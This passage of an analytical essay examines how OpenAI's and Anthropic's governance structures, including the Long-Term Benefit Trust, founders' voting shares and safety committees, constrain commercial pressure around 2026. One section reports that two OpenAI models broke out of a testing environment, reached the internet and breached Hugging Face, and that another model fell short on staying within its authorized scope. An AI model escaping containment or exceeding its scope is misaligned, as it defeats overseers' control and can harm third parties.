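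Gonzalez Rogers rejected the request in January 2026. Until 1964, only California's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. That year the state's supreme court allowed trustees and others with a "special interest" to sue, partly because it doubted that one public office could supervise every charity. In 2005 a California court allowed a donor that had funded a professorship to sue the UCLA Foundation on the grounds that the university had not hired a suitably qualified person. Gonzalez Rogers relied on this history, and on a respected summary of trust law that lists donors among those who can sue, to decide that Musk could go to trial.

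The trial revealed personal notes that Brockman wrote in November 2017, after OpenAI's founders had assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him", meaning Musk. He also wrote that it would be nice to be "making the billions". These remarks suggest that money mattered to at least one founder well before OpenAI took outside investment, but they don't establish that he broke the law.

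The court never decided that question. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found unanimously, after about 90 minutes, that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal. He had wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, undo the restructuring and make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

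The deadlines for Musk's lawsuit ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk did not file the case until August 2024, which was hard for him to explain because he had complained in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

Time limits on lawsuits make it hard to stop gradual commercial drift. A donor who sues over the first small concession can show little harm, but one who waits until the concessions add up to a broken promise may be too late to challenge the important ones. The limits therefore favor an organization that changes slowly, though courts have good reasons for them, since OpenAI's employees and investors had relied on its structure for years.

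The case gives donors some encouragement, because at least one federal judge thinks California law lets them enforce the purpose of their gifts. But a higher court could disagree, and donors have to act quickly. They may also have interests other than protecting the mission. Musk owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a rival. Members of the public, whom the mission is supposed to benefit, have no general right to sue. When California's supreme court allowed more people to sue over charities, it also wanted to spare charities from harassing lawsuits.

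### The pauses of 2026

The Safety and Security Committee had its first obvious opportunity to act in 2026. That summer two OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September OpenAI temporarily stopped training some of its most advanced models, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Days later it decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

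Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision to hold off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain at length but does not mention the committee, and neither does Israel National News. This coverage suggests that management made the decision, though the committee may have advised or approved it in private. Managers who know that a committee can block a release also have a reason to withdraw a doubtful model before the committee acts.

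Whatever part the committee played, this was a fairly easy test because management wanted to hold the model back and nobody had to overrule it. OpenAI had also added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its range the week before and said more would follow soon, so withholding this one must have done less harm to its business. The test would be much harder if managers wanted to release the company's only competitive product and the committee did not.

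The Hugging Face breach also exposed a possible gap in the committee's powers. The California agreement expressly lets the committee halt the release of a model, but the models that broke out were still being tested. The committee oversees the safety of development as well as deployment, and it can require "mitigation measures", so it could probably order changes to training or testing. However, OpenAI's lawyers could dispute the extent of that power. If dangerous events can happen before a release, the Foundation would do better to settle the question in advance.

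OpenAI must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. If the report included the committee's important decisions and the reasons for them, outsiders could see whether the committee had ever disagreed with management. The attorneys general could also ask about such disagreements at their regular meetings.

### The listing expected in 2027

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. That month, The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) summarized a New York Times report that the company was likely to wait until 2027 to list. Three people involved in the discussions said Altman had rejected any valuation below $1 trillion. His advisers were also worried about unsettled markets and the fall in SpaceX's shares after its listing.

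In September Altman gave another reason for waiting, ruling out a listing in 2026 and saying OpenAI had to concentrate on what safety and alignment would require. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026), Fortune's account of the interview, reports that the company would not rush to go public. Concern about safety had grown since June, so his explanation may well be sincere. But the earlier report suggests that OpenAI already had a financial reason to wait. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told employees in August that the company "will be a public company in 2027", and that the $122 billion it had raised gave it flexibility.

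Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure prevents it from getting a reasonable valuation when it lists, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. A listed OpenAI could stop selling its main product without considering its shareholders' interests, and shareholders could not replace the people who made that decision. Some investors will probably want a lower share price to compensate.

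Fried's prediction depends on how large a discount investors demand. Private investors put $122 billion into OpenAI five months after the restructuring, when its terms were public. SpaceX raised more than $85 billion in its listing although Musk kept control of the votes. Investors in a fast-growing company evidently accept having very little power. But they may accept control by a foundation less readily than control by a founder, because Musk loses money when SpaceX's shares fall, while the Foundation's directors may lose none of their own if OpenAI's do.

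If OpenAI asked for changes, California's attorney general could refuse, since the agreement continues until both parties consent in writing to end it. But some changes would not require a new agreement. For example, the Foundation's board could give the required notice, consent to weaker Class N rights and wait to see whether either state sued. Most of the directors voting on that consent could also be directors of the company, which would stand to raise more money.

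## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, TIME reported. Anthropic also has a mission guardian, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), but the trust elects directors instead of running the company, and a large enough majority of stockholders can abolish it.

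### A stockholder with no money at stake

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its first investment documents in 2021. It spent the next two years revising the design with law professors and outside lawyers, who also looked for weaknesses in it. In 2023 it replaced the committee with a purpose trust under Delaware law.

The trust has five seats for trustees. It holds all of Anthropic's Class T stock, which carries the right to elect and remove some of the company's directors. The stock originally had very limited economic rights. Under the share structure Anthropic drew up for its listing, it has none, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

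The trustees have to serve the same purpose as the company. They must make sure that Anthropic responsibly balances stockholders' returns, the interests of people it affects, and its public benefit. If safety researchers wanted another year to test a finished model, a trustee would have to consider what the delay would cost investors. OpenAI's directors must ignore that cost when they make decisions about safety.

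Anthropic's charter defines its public benefit very broadly. According to Willison (2026), the 2021 version committed the company to responsible AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. A trustee could use either wording to defend releasing a model or delaying it.

Trustees cannot hold a financial stake in Anthropic, and the trust has no endowment of Anthropic shares to protect. This gives the trust an advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, whose grants depend heavily on OpenAI's share price.

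Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Morley and colleagues explain that the short terms expose trustees to frequent evaluation by their peers. The short terms also make trustees easy to remove, since one who irritates the other four can lose the seat within a year, even if nobody has accused them of neglecting their duty.

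The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees have much more help of this kind than OpenAI's old board did, but they still have to know what to ask for.

Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain major actions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the forum writer loops (2026). The company's charter gives the trust five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half of the voting power, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The trust could talk to the directors in that time, but could hardly find good replacements for them.

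Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The known rules support this only indirectly, since they give the trust a right to notice but not a veto. If the trustees wanted the year's delay, they would first have to persuade the directors they had elected. If that failed, they could replace those directors, and the new ones would need enough votes on the board to order the delay. By contrast, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release itself.

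The longer route gives both sides time to negotiate, which makes a sudden crisis less likely, but it works poorly in an emergency that lasts a few days.

The trust's power over the chief executive is also indirect. In December 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson said that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. But once the trust elects a majority of the directors, those directors can dismiss the chief executive, as any board can. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen there too. Israel's assurance was therefore too strong, although it fairly described Anthropic at the time, when the trust could elect only one director.

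### From one seat to a majority

Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, or sooner if the company raised enough money. Its charter set the date for that majority as 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Anthropic raised the money quickly, and the trust gained the right to elect two of the five directors in July 2024 and a third that November.

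The trustees were due to elect their first director in the autumn of 2023 but did not announce one until May 2024, when they chose Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined the board later, as did Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis.

According to Anthropic, Narasimhan's appointment in the spring of 2026 gave trust-appointed directors a majority, with four of the seven seats. The majority came about a year before Anthropic's publicly promised deadline, but nearly a year and a half after the trust gained the right to it.

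The trust's directors lost their majority in May 2026, when Kreps resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted for a year's delay and the other three against it, Amodei would have decided.

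The seat was still empty on 7 October. The trustees may have had trouble finding the right person, but they evidently did not expect a dispute in which they would urgently need the vote. (Anthropic changed the rules for one of the trust's four seats when it prepared to list its shares.)

Three of the four directors the trust chose had run large companies, and none was known mainly for work on AI safety. Narasimhan and Liddell now make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Directors with this much experience would probably have handled Altman's dismissal better than OpenAI's board did. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 new medicines, which is relevant to judging whether a company has tested a dangerous product properly. But career executives may sympathize with managers who want to launch such a product.

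### Who can abolish the trust

Anthropic included a termination clause because it regarded the trust as an experiment that it might not get right the first time. If enough stockholders agree, they can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic announced that the number of votes required would rise as the trust gained power, but not what the number would be.

AI Lab Watch, a website that examines the safety practices of AI companies, obtained Anthropic's charter from Delaware in 2024 and published its voting thresholds. Changing the trust's position in the charter required 75% of the voting power until November 2025 and has required 85% since then. The Financial Times has reported that holders of 85% of the voting power can remove the trust.

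The charter's 85% threshold applies to all the votes stockholders hold, not just those they cast. If holders of 10% of the votes did not vote, the proposal would need more than 94% of the remaining votes. Anyone with more than 15% of the votes could defeat it alone.

The charter also provided a second route, which needs the consent of three groups:

- holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock
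- holders of half of the Series A stock, which Anthropic sold in its first funding round
- holders of 75% of the voting power of the other preferred stock

This route can require far fewer votes. Suppose the founders hold 20% of all votes, Series A investors 10%, other preferred stockholders 50%, and everyone else, including employees, 20%. The first three groups could then approve the change with 15%, 5% and 37.5% of all votes, or 57.5% in total. Before November 2025, a bare majority of each group was enough. AI Lab Watch found this hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of "sufficiently large supermajorities".

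Investors cannot use the second route without the founders. If the seven founders held equal stakes, six of them would have to agree. The founders can also block the first route if they hold more than 15% of the votes. The trust is therefore fairly safe if only investors oppose it, but much less safe if the founders join them.

The directors offer further protection. According to AI Lab Watch, the charter required 75% of the board to approve such a change, which would mean six of seven directors. Trust-appointed directors could block it if they voted together.

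But the trust also depends on a separate document, the trust agreement. After reading the charter as Anthropic amended it in September 2026, loops found no provision that would let other stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the agreement. Stockholders might therefore be able to dissolve the trust or replace its trustees without the board's approval. (Anthropic planned further changes to its voting rules for the listing, which affect who can overrule the trust.)

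### Does the clause make trustees moderate or weak?

Jesse Fried thinks Anthropic's arrangement is better than OpenAI's because of the termination clause. He told Gioino that trustees do not want investors to remove them, so they will probably back off if investors strongly object to their plans. Trustees can push the company in a certain direction, he said, but "can't go too far". Fried worries mainly about guardians who do too much, as he thinks the Ben & Jerry's board did.

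Suppose the trustees want the year's delay but expect stockholders to abolish the trust if a delay lasts longer than three months. They would do better to ask for three months. The researchers would get some extra testing, investors would lose less, and the trustees would keep their power for the next dispute. Fried would probably count this as a success.

The compromise looks much worse if the model really needs a year of testing. In an article arguing that the trust may be powerless, AI Lab Watch pointed out that the threat of using the clause might be enough for stockholders to influence the trustees. A guardian that gives way whenever stockholders strongly object can protect the mission only when doing so costs stockholders fairly little.

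AI Lab Watch wrote this before seeing the charter, and worried that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might control enough shares to reach the threshold easily. The charter makes that less likely, because the count excludes nonvoting preferred stock and the threshold is now so high. AI Lab Watch called the charter's terms a small improvement on what it had feared. Its main complaint was about secrecy, and it did not claim that the trust should have as much power as possible, since somebody may need to intervene if the trustees act illegitimately.

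Fried and AI Lab Watch largely agree about how the clause affects trustees but differ over which disputes matter most. In an ordinary disagreement, 85% of the votes would be very hard to collect, so the trustees have considerable freedom. But Anthropic created the trust mainly for extreme events. A decision to stop selling a dangerous but very profitable model could cost stockholders hundreds of billions of dollars, which would give them the strongest reason to organize a vote.

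Even then, the trustees would have some advantages. If their directors had a majority, they could order a delay at once, while stockholders would need time to act. To defeat the first route, the trustees would have to persuade holders of only a little more than 15% of the votes. This seems achievable if the evidence of danger was strong, especially if some founders believed it. The clause therefore gives outside investors less power than the word "veto" in the title of Gioino's article suggests, but it does little to protect the trust from a united group of founders and investors.

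The company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, can also go to court to enforce the trust. AI Lab Watch first suspected that this was a way to undermine the trustees. It later reported that an independent person had said such provisions are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the trust's rules.

That explanation is reassuring about honest trustees, but it doesn't address trustees who are too passive. The only parties known to have the right to sue them are the company and its stockholders. Members of the public have no such right, and Anthropic has made no agreement with state attorneys general like the one that lets California supervise the OpenAI Foundation. An outsider who thinks the trustees are neglecting the mission therefore probably cannot take them to court.

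Fried also sees a drawback when the trust works as intended. Managers and investors need support from the trust or its directors, and this can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving company. Supporters of a mission guardian see some delay as the purpose of the arrangement. But the need for support could also slow a decision that makes Anthropic's products safer, such as replacing a manager who has neglected security.

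### Who has served

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search for people who understood AI's risks and its effects on society.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 | |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | 2023 | April 2024 |
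| Kanika Bahl | International development | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Nonprofit management | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics and central banking | July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | October 2026 | |

As of 21 October 2026, the trustees were Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, and one seat was vacant (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

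The first trustees had closer ties than later ones to the community worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. He and Robinson were connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has long supported AI safety research. Anthropic has since favored trustees with policy, security and institutional experience. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said the trust needed leaders who understood AI's part in competition between nations.

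Because of this change, the blogger thezvi describes the trust in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The description fits the trustees' careers, but the newer trustees bring useful experience. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve, which is designed to make unpopular decisions under political pressure, through the 2008 financial crisis. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government on defense and technology, and should be able to follow a technical argument about a dangerous test result.

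Some distance from the AI industry can also help, as Tallarita argued, but it would be a drawback in a dispute over what a test result means. Because none of the trustees is an AI safety researcher, they would have to rely on outside advisers or on Anthropic's own staff, some of whom might want to release the model. They could ask the company to pay for advice but would still have to choose between conflicting experts. Christiano, who could have helped them choose, now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

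Cuéllar left the trust after about seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. A rule against owning stock does not stop a trustee from hoping for a well-paid job at the company, and that hope is a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Cuéllar's move does not show that he was soft on Anthropic as a trustee, but the company could reduce the problem by making former trustees wait a year or two before joining it.

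The trust has also rarely been at full strength. AI Lab Watch complained in 2024 that the trust had not replaced either Matheny or Christiano. It had only three trustees before Bernanke joined in July 2026, and it had three again from Cuéllar's departure in August until October. If the trust decides by majority vote, two trustees could have chosen most of the board of a company that investors had valued at $965 billion in May.

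Only Shah remains from the first five trustees. Frequent departures make it harder for trustees to develop the sense of ownership that seems to help foundation-owned companies. However, trustees who stayed for decades could become complacent or pursue their own causes.

### The unpublished agreement

Anthropic has publicly described the trust since 2023, but it did not publish the trust agreement for at least three years. Bilanz reported on 22 October 2026 that the trust's rules remained undisclosed while Anthropic was seeking investors for its listing. The company's public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission then described the trust's main powers. It is less clear whether Anthropic also published the full agreement.

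The agreement matters because a summary may leave out important exceptions. It should show, for example, whether stockholders can replace trustees without abolishing the trust, and how many trustees must agree to remove a director. A second document, the voting agreement, was also private in early October. According to loops, the charter implied that the trust was a party to the voting agreement, which could therefore limit which directors the trust appoints.

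AI Lab Watch suspected that Anthropic kept the details private because they were weak and would embarrass the company. That is reasonable, given that Anthropic uses the trust to win public confidence, but companies also keep contracts private out of habit or on their lawyers' advice. AI Lab Watch suggested having an auditor read the agreement and publish an assessment, which would have protected any confidential terms. Anthropic could at least have published the voting thresholds, which outsiders had to find in the charter.

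Readers of AI Lab Watch's article distinguished a board that is ineffective by design from one that is ineffective in practice. Publishing the agreement would help people judge the design, but they would still learn little from it about whether the trustees ask difficult questions or what happens when they do not like the answers.

### What the trust has done in practice

No clash between the trust and Anthropic's management has become public. Fried called the arrangement untested when the company filed confidentially for its listing in June 2026, and it was still untested just before the listing. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, said that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Anthropic had already faced several decisions in which pursuing its mission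 was costly.

Anthropic had a working version of its AI model, Claude, in 2022 but did not offer it to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained a large lead with the public. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, the first Claude was available only to users Anthropic had approved. The company opened Claude 2 to everyone in July 2023.

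The trust did not yet exist when Anthropic made this decision, and the committee in the 2021 documents was not due to elect a director until 2023. The episode therefore supports the view that committed founders can put a mission first without a guardian. But Anthropic was then a small company with few customers to lose. Holding back a model would cost its stockholders far more in 2026.

Anthropic's safety policy had promised to pause model development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Its filing for the listing took a similar position. According to thezvi, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would slow development only as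 part of an industry-wide effort.

A serious argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may lose influence to a less careful rival. But the revised promise is least likely to apply when commercial pressure is greatest, because companies in a close race rarely have a significant lead. A guardian ought to examine a change like this closely.

Anthropic rewrote the policy, and there is no public record of what the trustees thought. They may have agreed with the new version or persuaded managers to soften it. The trust had been entitled to appoint a majority of the board since November 2024, but its appointees still did not hold a majority in February 2026. Trustees determined to keep the old pledge could have filled those seats earlier with people who would defend it. Of the decisions Anthropic made before its listing, this one gives critics their best evidence, though it shows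 a lack of visible resistance by the trust rather than a failed attempt to resist.

Anthropic fought a legal battle with the Defense Department over the use of its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*. The company wanted to keep restrictions on some military uses, including fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. This put it in conflict with a powerful customer that could also make trouble for it elsewhere in government.

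Anthropic's management conducted the dispute. The trustees may have supported it privately, and managers who know that a trust chooses most of the directors have less to fear from investors who want them to compromise. But nothing public shows that the trustees started the dispute or influenced how far Anthropic took it. Like the decision about Claude in 2022, the dispute is better evidence of what the company's leaders were willing to do than of the trust's influence.

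**Releasing Mythos.** The trustees had a more visible part in the decision about Mythos, a model whose abilities raised concerns about cybersecurity, and reportedly advised Anthropic on its release. The trust's role includes advising management on major decisions about AI's risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The report suggests that Anthropic consulted the trustees on an important decision, whereas OpenAI's old board was not consulted about the release of ChatGPT.

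When the trustees give advice, management still makes the decision. To tell whether the trustees made a difference, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic planned before consulting them and what it changed afterwards. The clearest intervention came from the government, when Anthropic temporarily withdrew two models, Mythos and Fable, in June 2026 during a dispute with the Trump administration over the models' cybersecurity.

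## Anthropic's stock market listing and its founders' share

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it gave its seven founders a majority of the votes on most stockholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust kept its right to elect most of the board, with a restriction on one seat. The trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, therefore share the role of mission guardian with founders who have a large one.

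The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic priced them at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set the week before, according to The Tech Portal. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous stock market listing, and valued the company at about $1.1 trillion. Buyers knew they would have very little say in how Anthropic was run. They might have paid more for shares in an ordinary company, but the two guardians did not stop Anthropic from raising this much.

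### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in October, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and most other stockholders | General matters, with one vote a share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
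| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the founders, Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of the trust's directors | None |

General matters include stockholder proposals and the election of three of the seven directors. All the Class A shares together have 49.9% of the votes on these matters, so the founders, with their single share, would still outvote a bidder who bought them all.

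The Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the votes even if Anthropic issues more stock. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that the founders' votes do not depend on their economic stake and will not be diluted, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Mark Zuckerberg would lose control of Meta if he sold enough of his shares. Anthropic's founders can sell or give away much more of their stock without losing control, although each has to keep a minimum holding.

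Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4% (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*, citing the final prospectus). Together they own more than a quarter of the company but have no general vote, because their shares are Class N. These shares generally convert to Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer. According to thezvi, Anthropic also promised at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which will hold Class N shares and have no general vote either.

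### How seven founders use one share

Financial Express reports that each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and chair of the board, therefore need two of the other five founders to agree with them. Four founders who opposed the Amodeis could use the whole 50.1% against them, including in the election of directors.

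No one at Meta or SpaceX can outvote the founder in this way. If one of Anthropic's seven founders loses interest in the mission, the other six may still care about it. But the seven left OpenAI together and have stayed united since, so they may also make the same mistakes.

According to The Straits Times, a founder leaves the LLC by dying, quitting the company or selling too many shares, and can also lose the position for "cause". As members leave, each remaining member's vote counts for more. If only three members were left, two of them could direct a majority of the general vote at a company worth more than $1 trillion.

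The founders' control starts to end when no more than two founders or their successors remain, and a transition period follows. Because the rule counts successors, the Class F share could stay in force after several of the original seven founders had gone. Anthropic's employees would lose their Class E shares when the Class F share expired.

Class A stockholders would then have all the general votes. KSL reports that Anthropic would divide its board into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, to make a takeover harder. An investor who bought most of the Class A shares would need several annual elections to fill all the seats open to ordinary stockholders. The long terms might also slow the trust down, unless it kept its power to remove its own directors at any time.

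### The seventh seat

Reports of the listing differ on how many directors the trust elects. The Tech Portal and The Straits Times say four of seven. HeadTopics, summarizing a CTV News report, says the trust elects only three outright and nominates a seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

Both versions are partly right. Zinner, who worked from the final prospectus, found that the trust elects four directors but needs an extra approval for one of them. This matches thezvi's reading of the October filing, that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the rest. The extra approval also explains why Anthropic wrote in the filing that the trust "generally" has the power to elect and remove its directors.

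This seat determines who has a majority, because the trust can choose three directors freely and the founders can elect three with their share. Suppose Anthropic's safety researchers want another year to test a finished model. If the trust's three directors vote for the delay and the founders' three vote against it, the seventh director decides the outcome.

Only the trust can elect someone to the seat, but the committee can block its choice, and HeadTopics reports that the founders are likely to control the committee. The trust and the founders therefore have to agree on a person. Once elected, that person is unusually independent, because neither side can remove them alone.

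If they cannot agree, the seat may stay empty, which would usually help the founders. Several founders run the company, and a board split three to three could not stop them from releasing a model.

Anthropic's nominating committee limits the trust's power over the board. Nasdaq normally requires a company's nominating committee to be independent, but it exempts "controlled companies", in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. According to KSL, it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee.

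A board can normally change the membership of its own committees. If the seventh director sided with the trust's three directors, the four of them might be able to replace the nominating committee and end the founders' influence over the seventh seat, unless Anthropic's charter or bylaws prevent it. The founders therefore have good reason to be careful about whom they approve for that seat.

### Who can still abolish the trust

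Before the listing, either holders of 85% of the voting power or the founders together with certain groups of investors could overrule the trustees. The vote count excluded the trust's own stock, according to Longterm Wiki.

Some power to overrule the trust survived the listing. After reading the October filing, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees can overrule it together. Anthropic also planned for the possible disappearance of the Class T stock, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as KSL quotes from the filing. It is less clear whether the 85% rule still applies and, if so, whether the Class F share counts toward it.

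If both are true, outside investors cannot abolish the trust on their own, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the vote. The founders cannot abolish it with their special share alone either. They would need another 34.9% of the total vote, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

The founders already own some of the Class A shares. The prospectus lists about 1.7 billion for the seven of them, including some options and other rights to stock. At $83 a share, a value of $1.1 trillion implies about 13.3 billion shares in total, so the founders have roughly 13% of the company. If Amazon's and Google's holdings are the only large blocks without votes, the founders have around 18% of the Class A shares. That would give them 59% of the general vote, and they would need a little under two-thirds of the remaining Class A votes to reach 85%.

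If instead the 85% rule survived but the Class F share does not count, the founders could still block a vote to abolish the trust, because their 18% is more than the 15% they would need. But if they gave away a fifth of their shares, or two of them sided with other investors, they could no longer be sure of blocking it.

The route thezvi describes depends on the employees' Class E shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), citing The Information, says these shares carry tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. According to thezvi, an employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

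Anthropic has thus given the most votes to the employees who have promised to give away the most stock. They probably care more than most about the mission, and they would keep less of any gain in the share price. But their charities would benefit from a higher price, and the employees work for the founders. In 2023, OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive within days, though many of them also cared about safety. If Anthropic's founders wanted to abolish its trust, they would have a good chance of persuading their employees, especially if they could argue that the trustees were endangering the company.

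Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust, wrote that the power to overrule it protects stockholders' interests. After the listing, ordinary stockholders cannot use this power if the founders oppose doing so.

This also changes Jesse Fried's argument that trustees will behave moderately because they fear removal by investors. At the listed company, trustees who want to keep their power have to worry mainly about the founders. They can take a position that costs outside investors a great deal, as long as the founders at least tolerate it. Opposing the founders is much riskier, although it may sometimes be the trust's most important job.

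### Can two guardians cover for each other?

The best reason to have both founders and trustees as guardians is that they are likely to fail in different ways. Founders know the technology and can act at once, but their wealth and pride depend on the company. The trustees don't have these conflicts of interest, but they serve part-time and rely on others for information. If each group had a 20% chance of failing in a crisis, and the two failures were unrelated, there would be only a 4% chance of both failing.

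But the failures are probably related. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees must tell the nominating committee before they appoint new ones. Both groups also get most of their information about Anthropic's models from the same staff. If the founders failed 20% of the time and the trust failed in half of those cases, both would fail 10% of the time. That is still better than relying on the founders alone, but only if the trust can stop them when they are wrong.

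If the founders want to delay a model and the trustees are indifferent, the founders can do so because they manage the company and investors cannot remove them. If the trustees want the delay and the founders do not, the trust needs the seventh director's vote, so it may not be able to force one. The founders can therefore make up for a weak trust much more easily than the trust can make up for founders who have drifted from the mission.

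Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on matters such as AI safety only up to a point, HeadTopics reports. He drew a comparison with Twitter in 2022, when Elon Musk offered a high price for the company. Twitter's directors had to choose between their duty to accept the money and their wish to resist him. The directors of a public benefit corporation might have had to consider other factors too.

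Anthropic has stronger protection than that against an unwanted buyer, because the founders can vote down a merger. The comparison is less helpful for ordinary safety decisions. Anthropic's managers could shorten a test or release a model too early without a takeover, and the founders' votes would protect them from investors whether or not they were right.

Sarah Kreps, the Cornell professor who expects the real test to come when the public benefit is costly, also worries about echo chambers in Silicon Valley. She told CTV that leaders in them truly believe their work benefits humanity. Such leaders may not ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit. Her point applies more to the founders than to most of the trustees, because the founders have spent years building the technology and may find it hard to imagine that the world would be better off without their next model. Voting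 power does not correct a sincere mistake of this kind. Trustees from outside the industry might notice it, but they would have to be willing to say so to people who know far more about AI than they do.

Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, asked Roberto Tallarita what would make a company's commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. After the crisis at OpenAI, Tallarita had argued that a company with a social purpose must limit the power of both its executives and its investors. Anthropic's structure does this unevenly. It limits investors about as tightly as a listed company can, but the executives who run Anthropic share control of 50.1% of the general vote and have influence over the seat that decides the board's majority.

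Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, asks who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the mission. For now, the founders usually can and the trust sometimes can. Once most of the founders have left, thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic, but he thinks this will happen well after the date by which Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. If he is right about both, the trust will gain its full power only after the company has made the decisions for which the trust's designers most wanted a disinterested guardian.

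### Suppliers, staff and the share price

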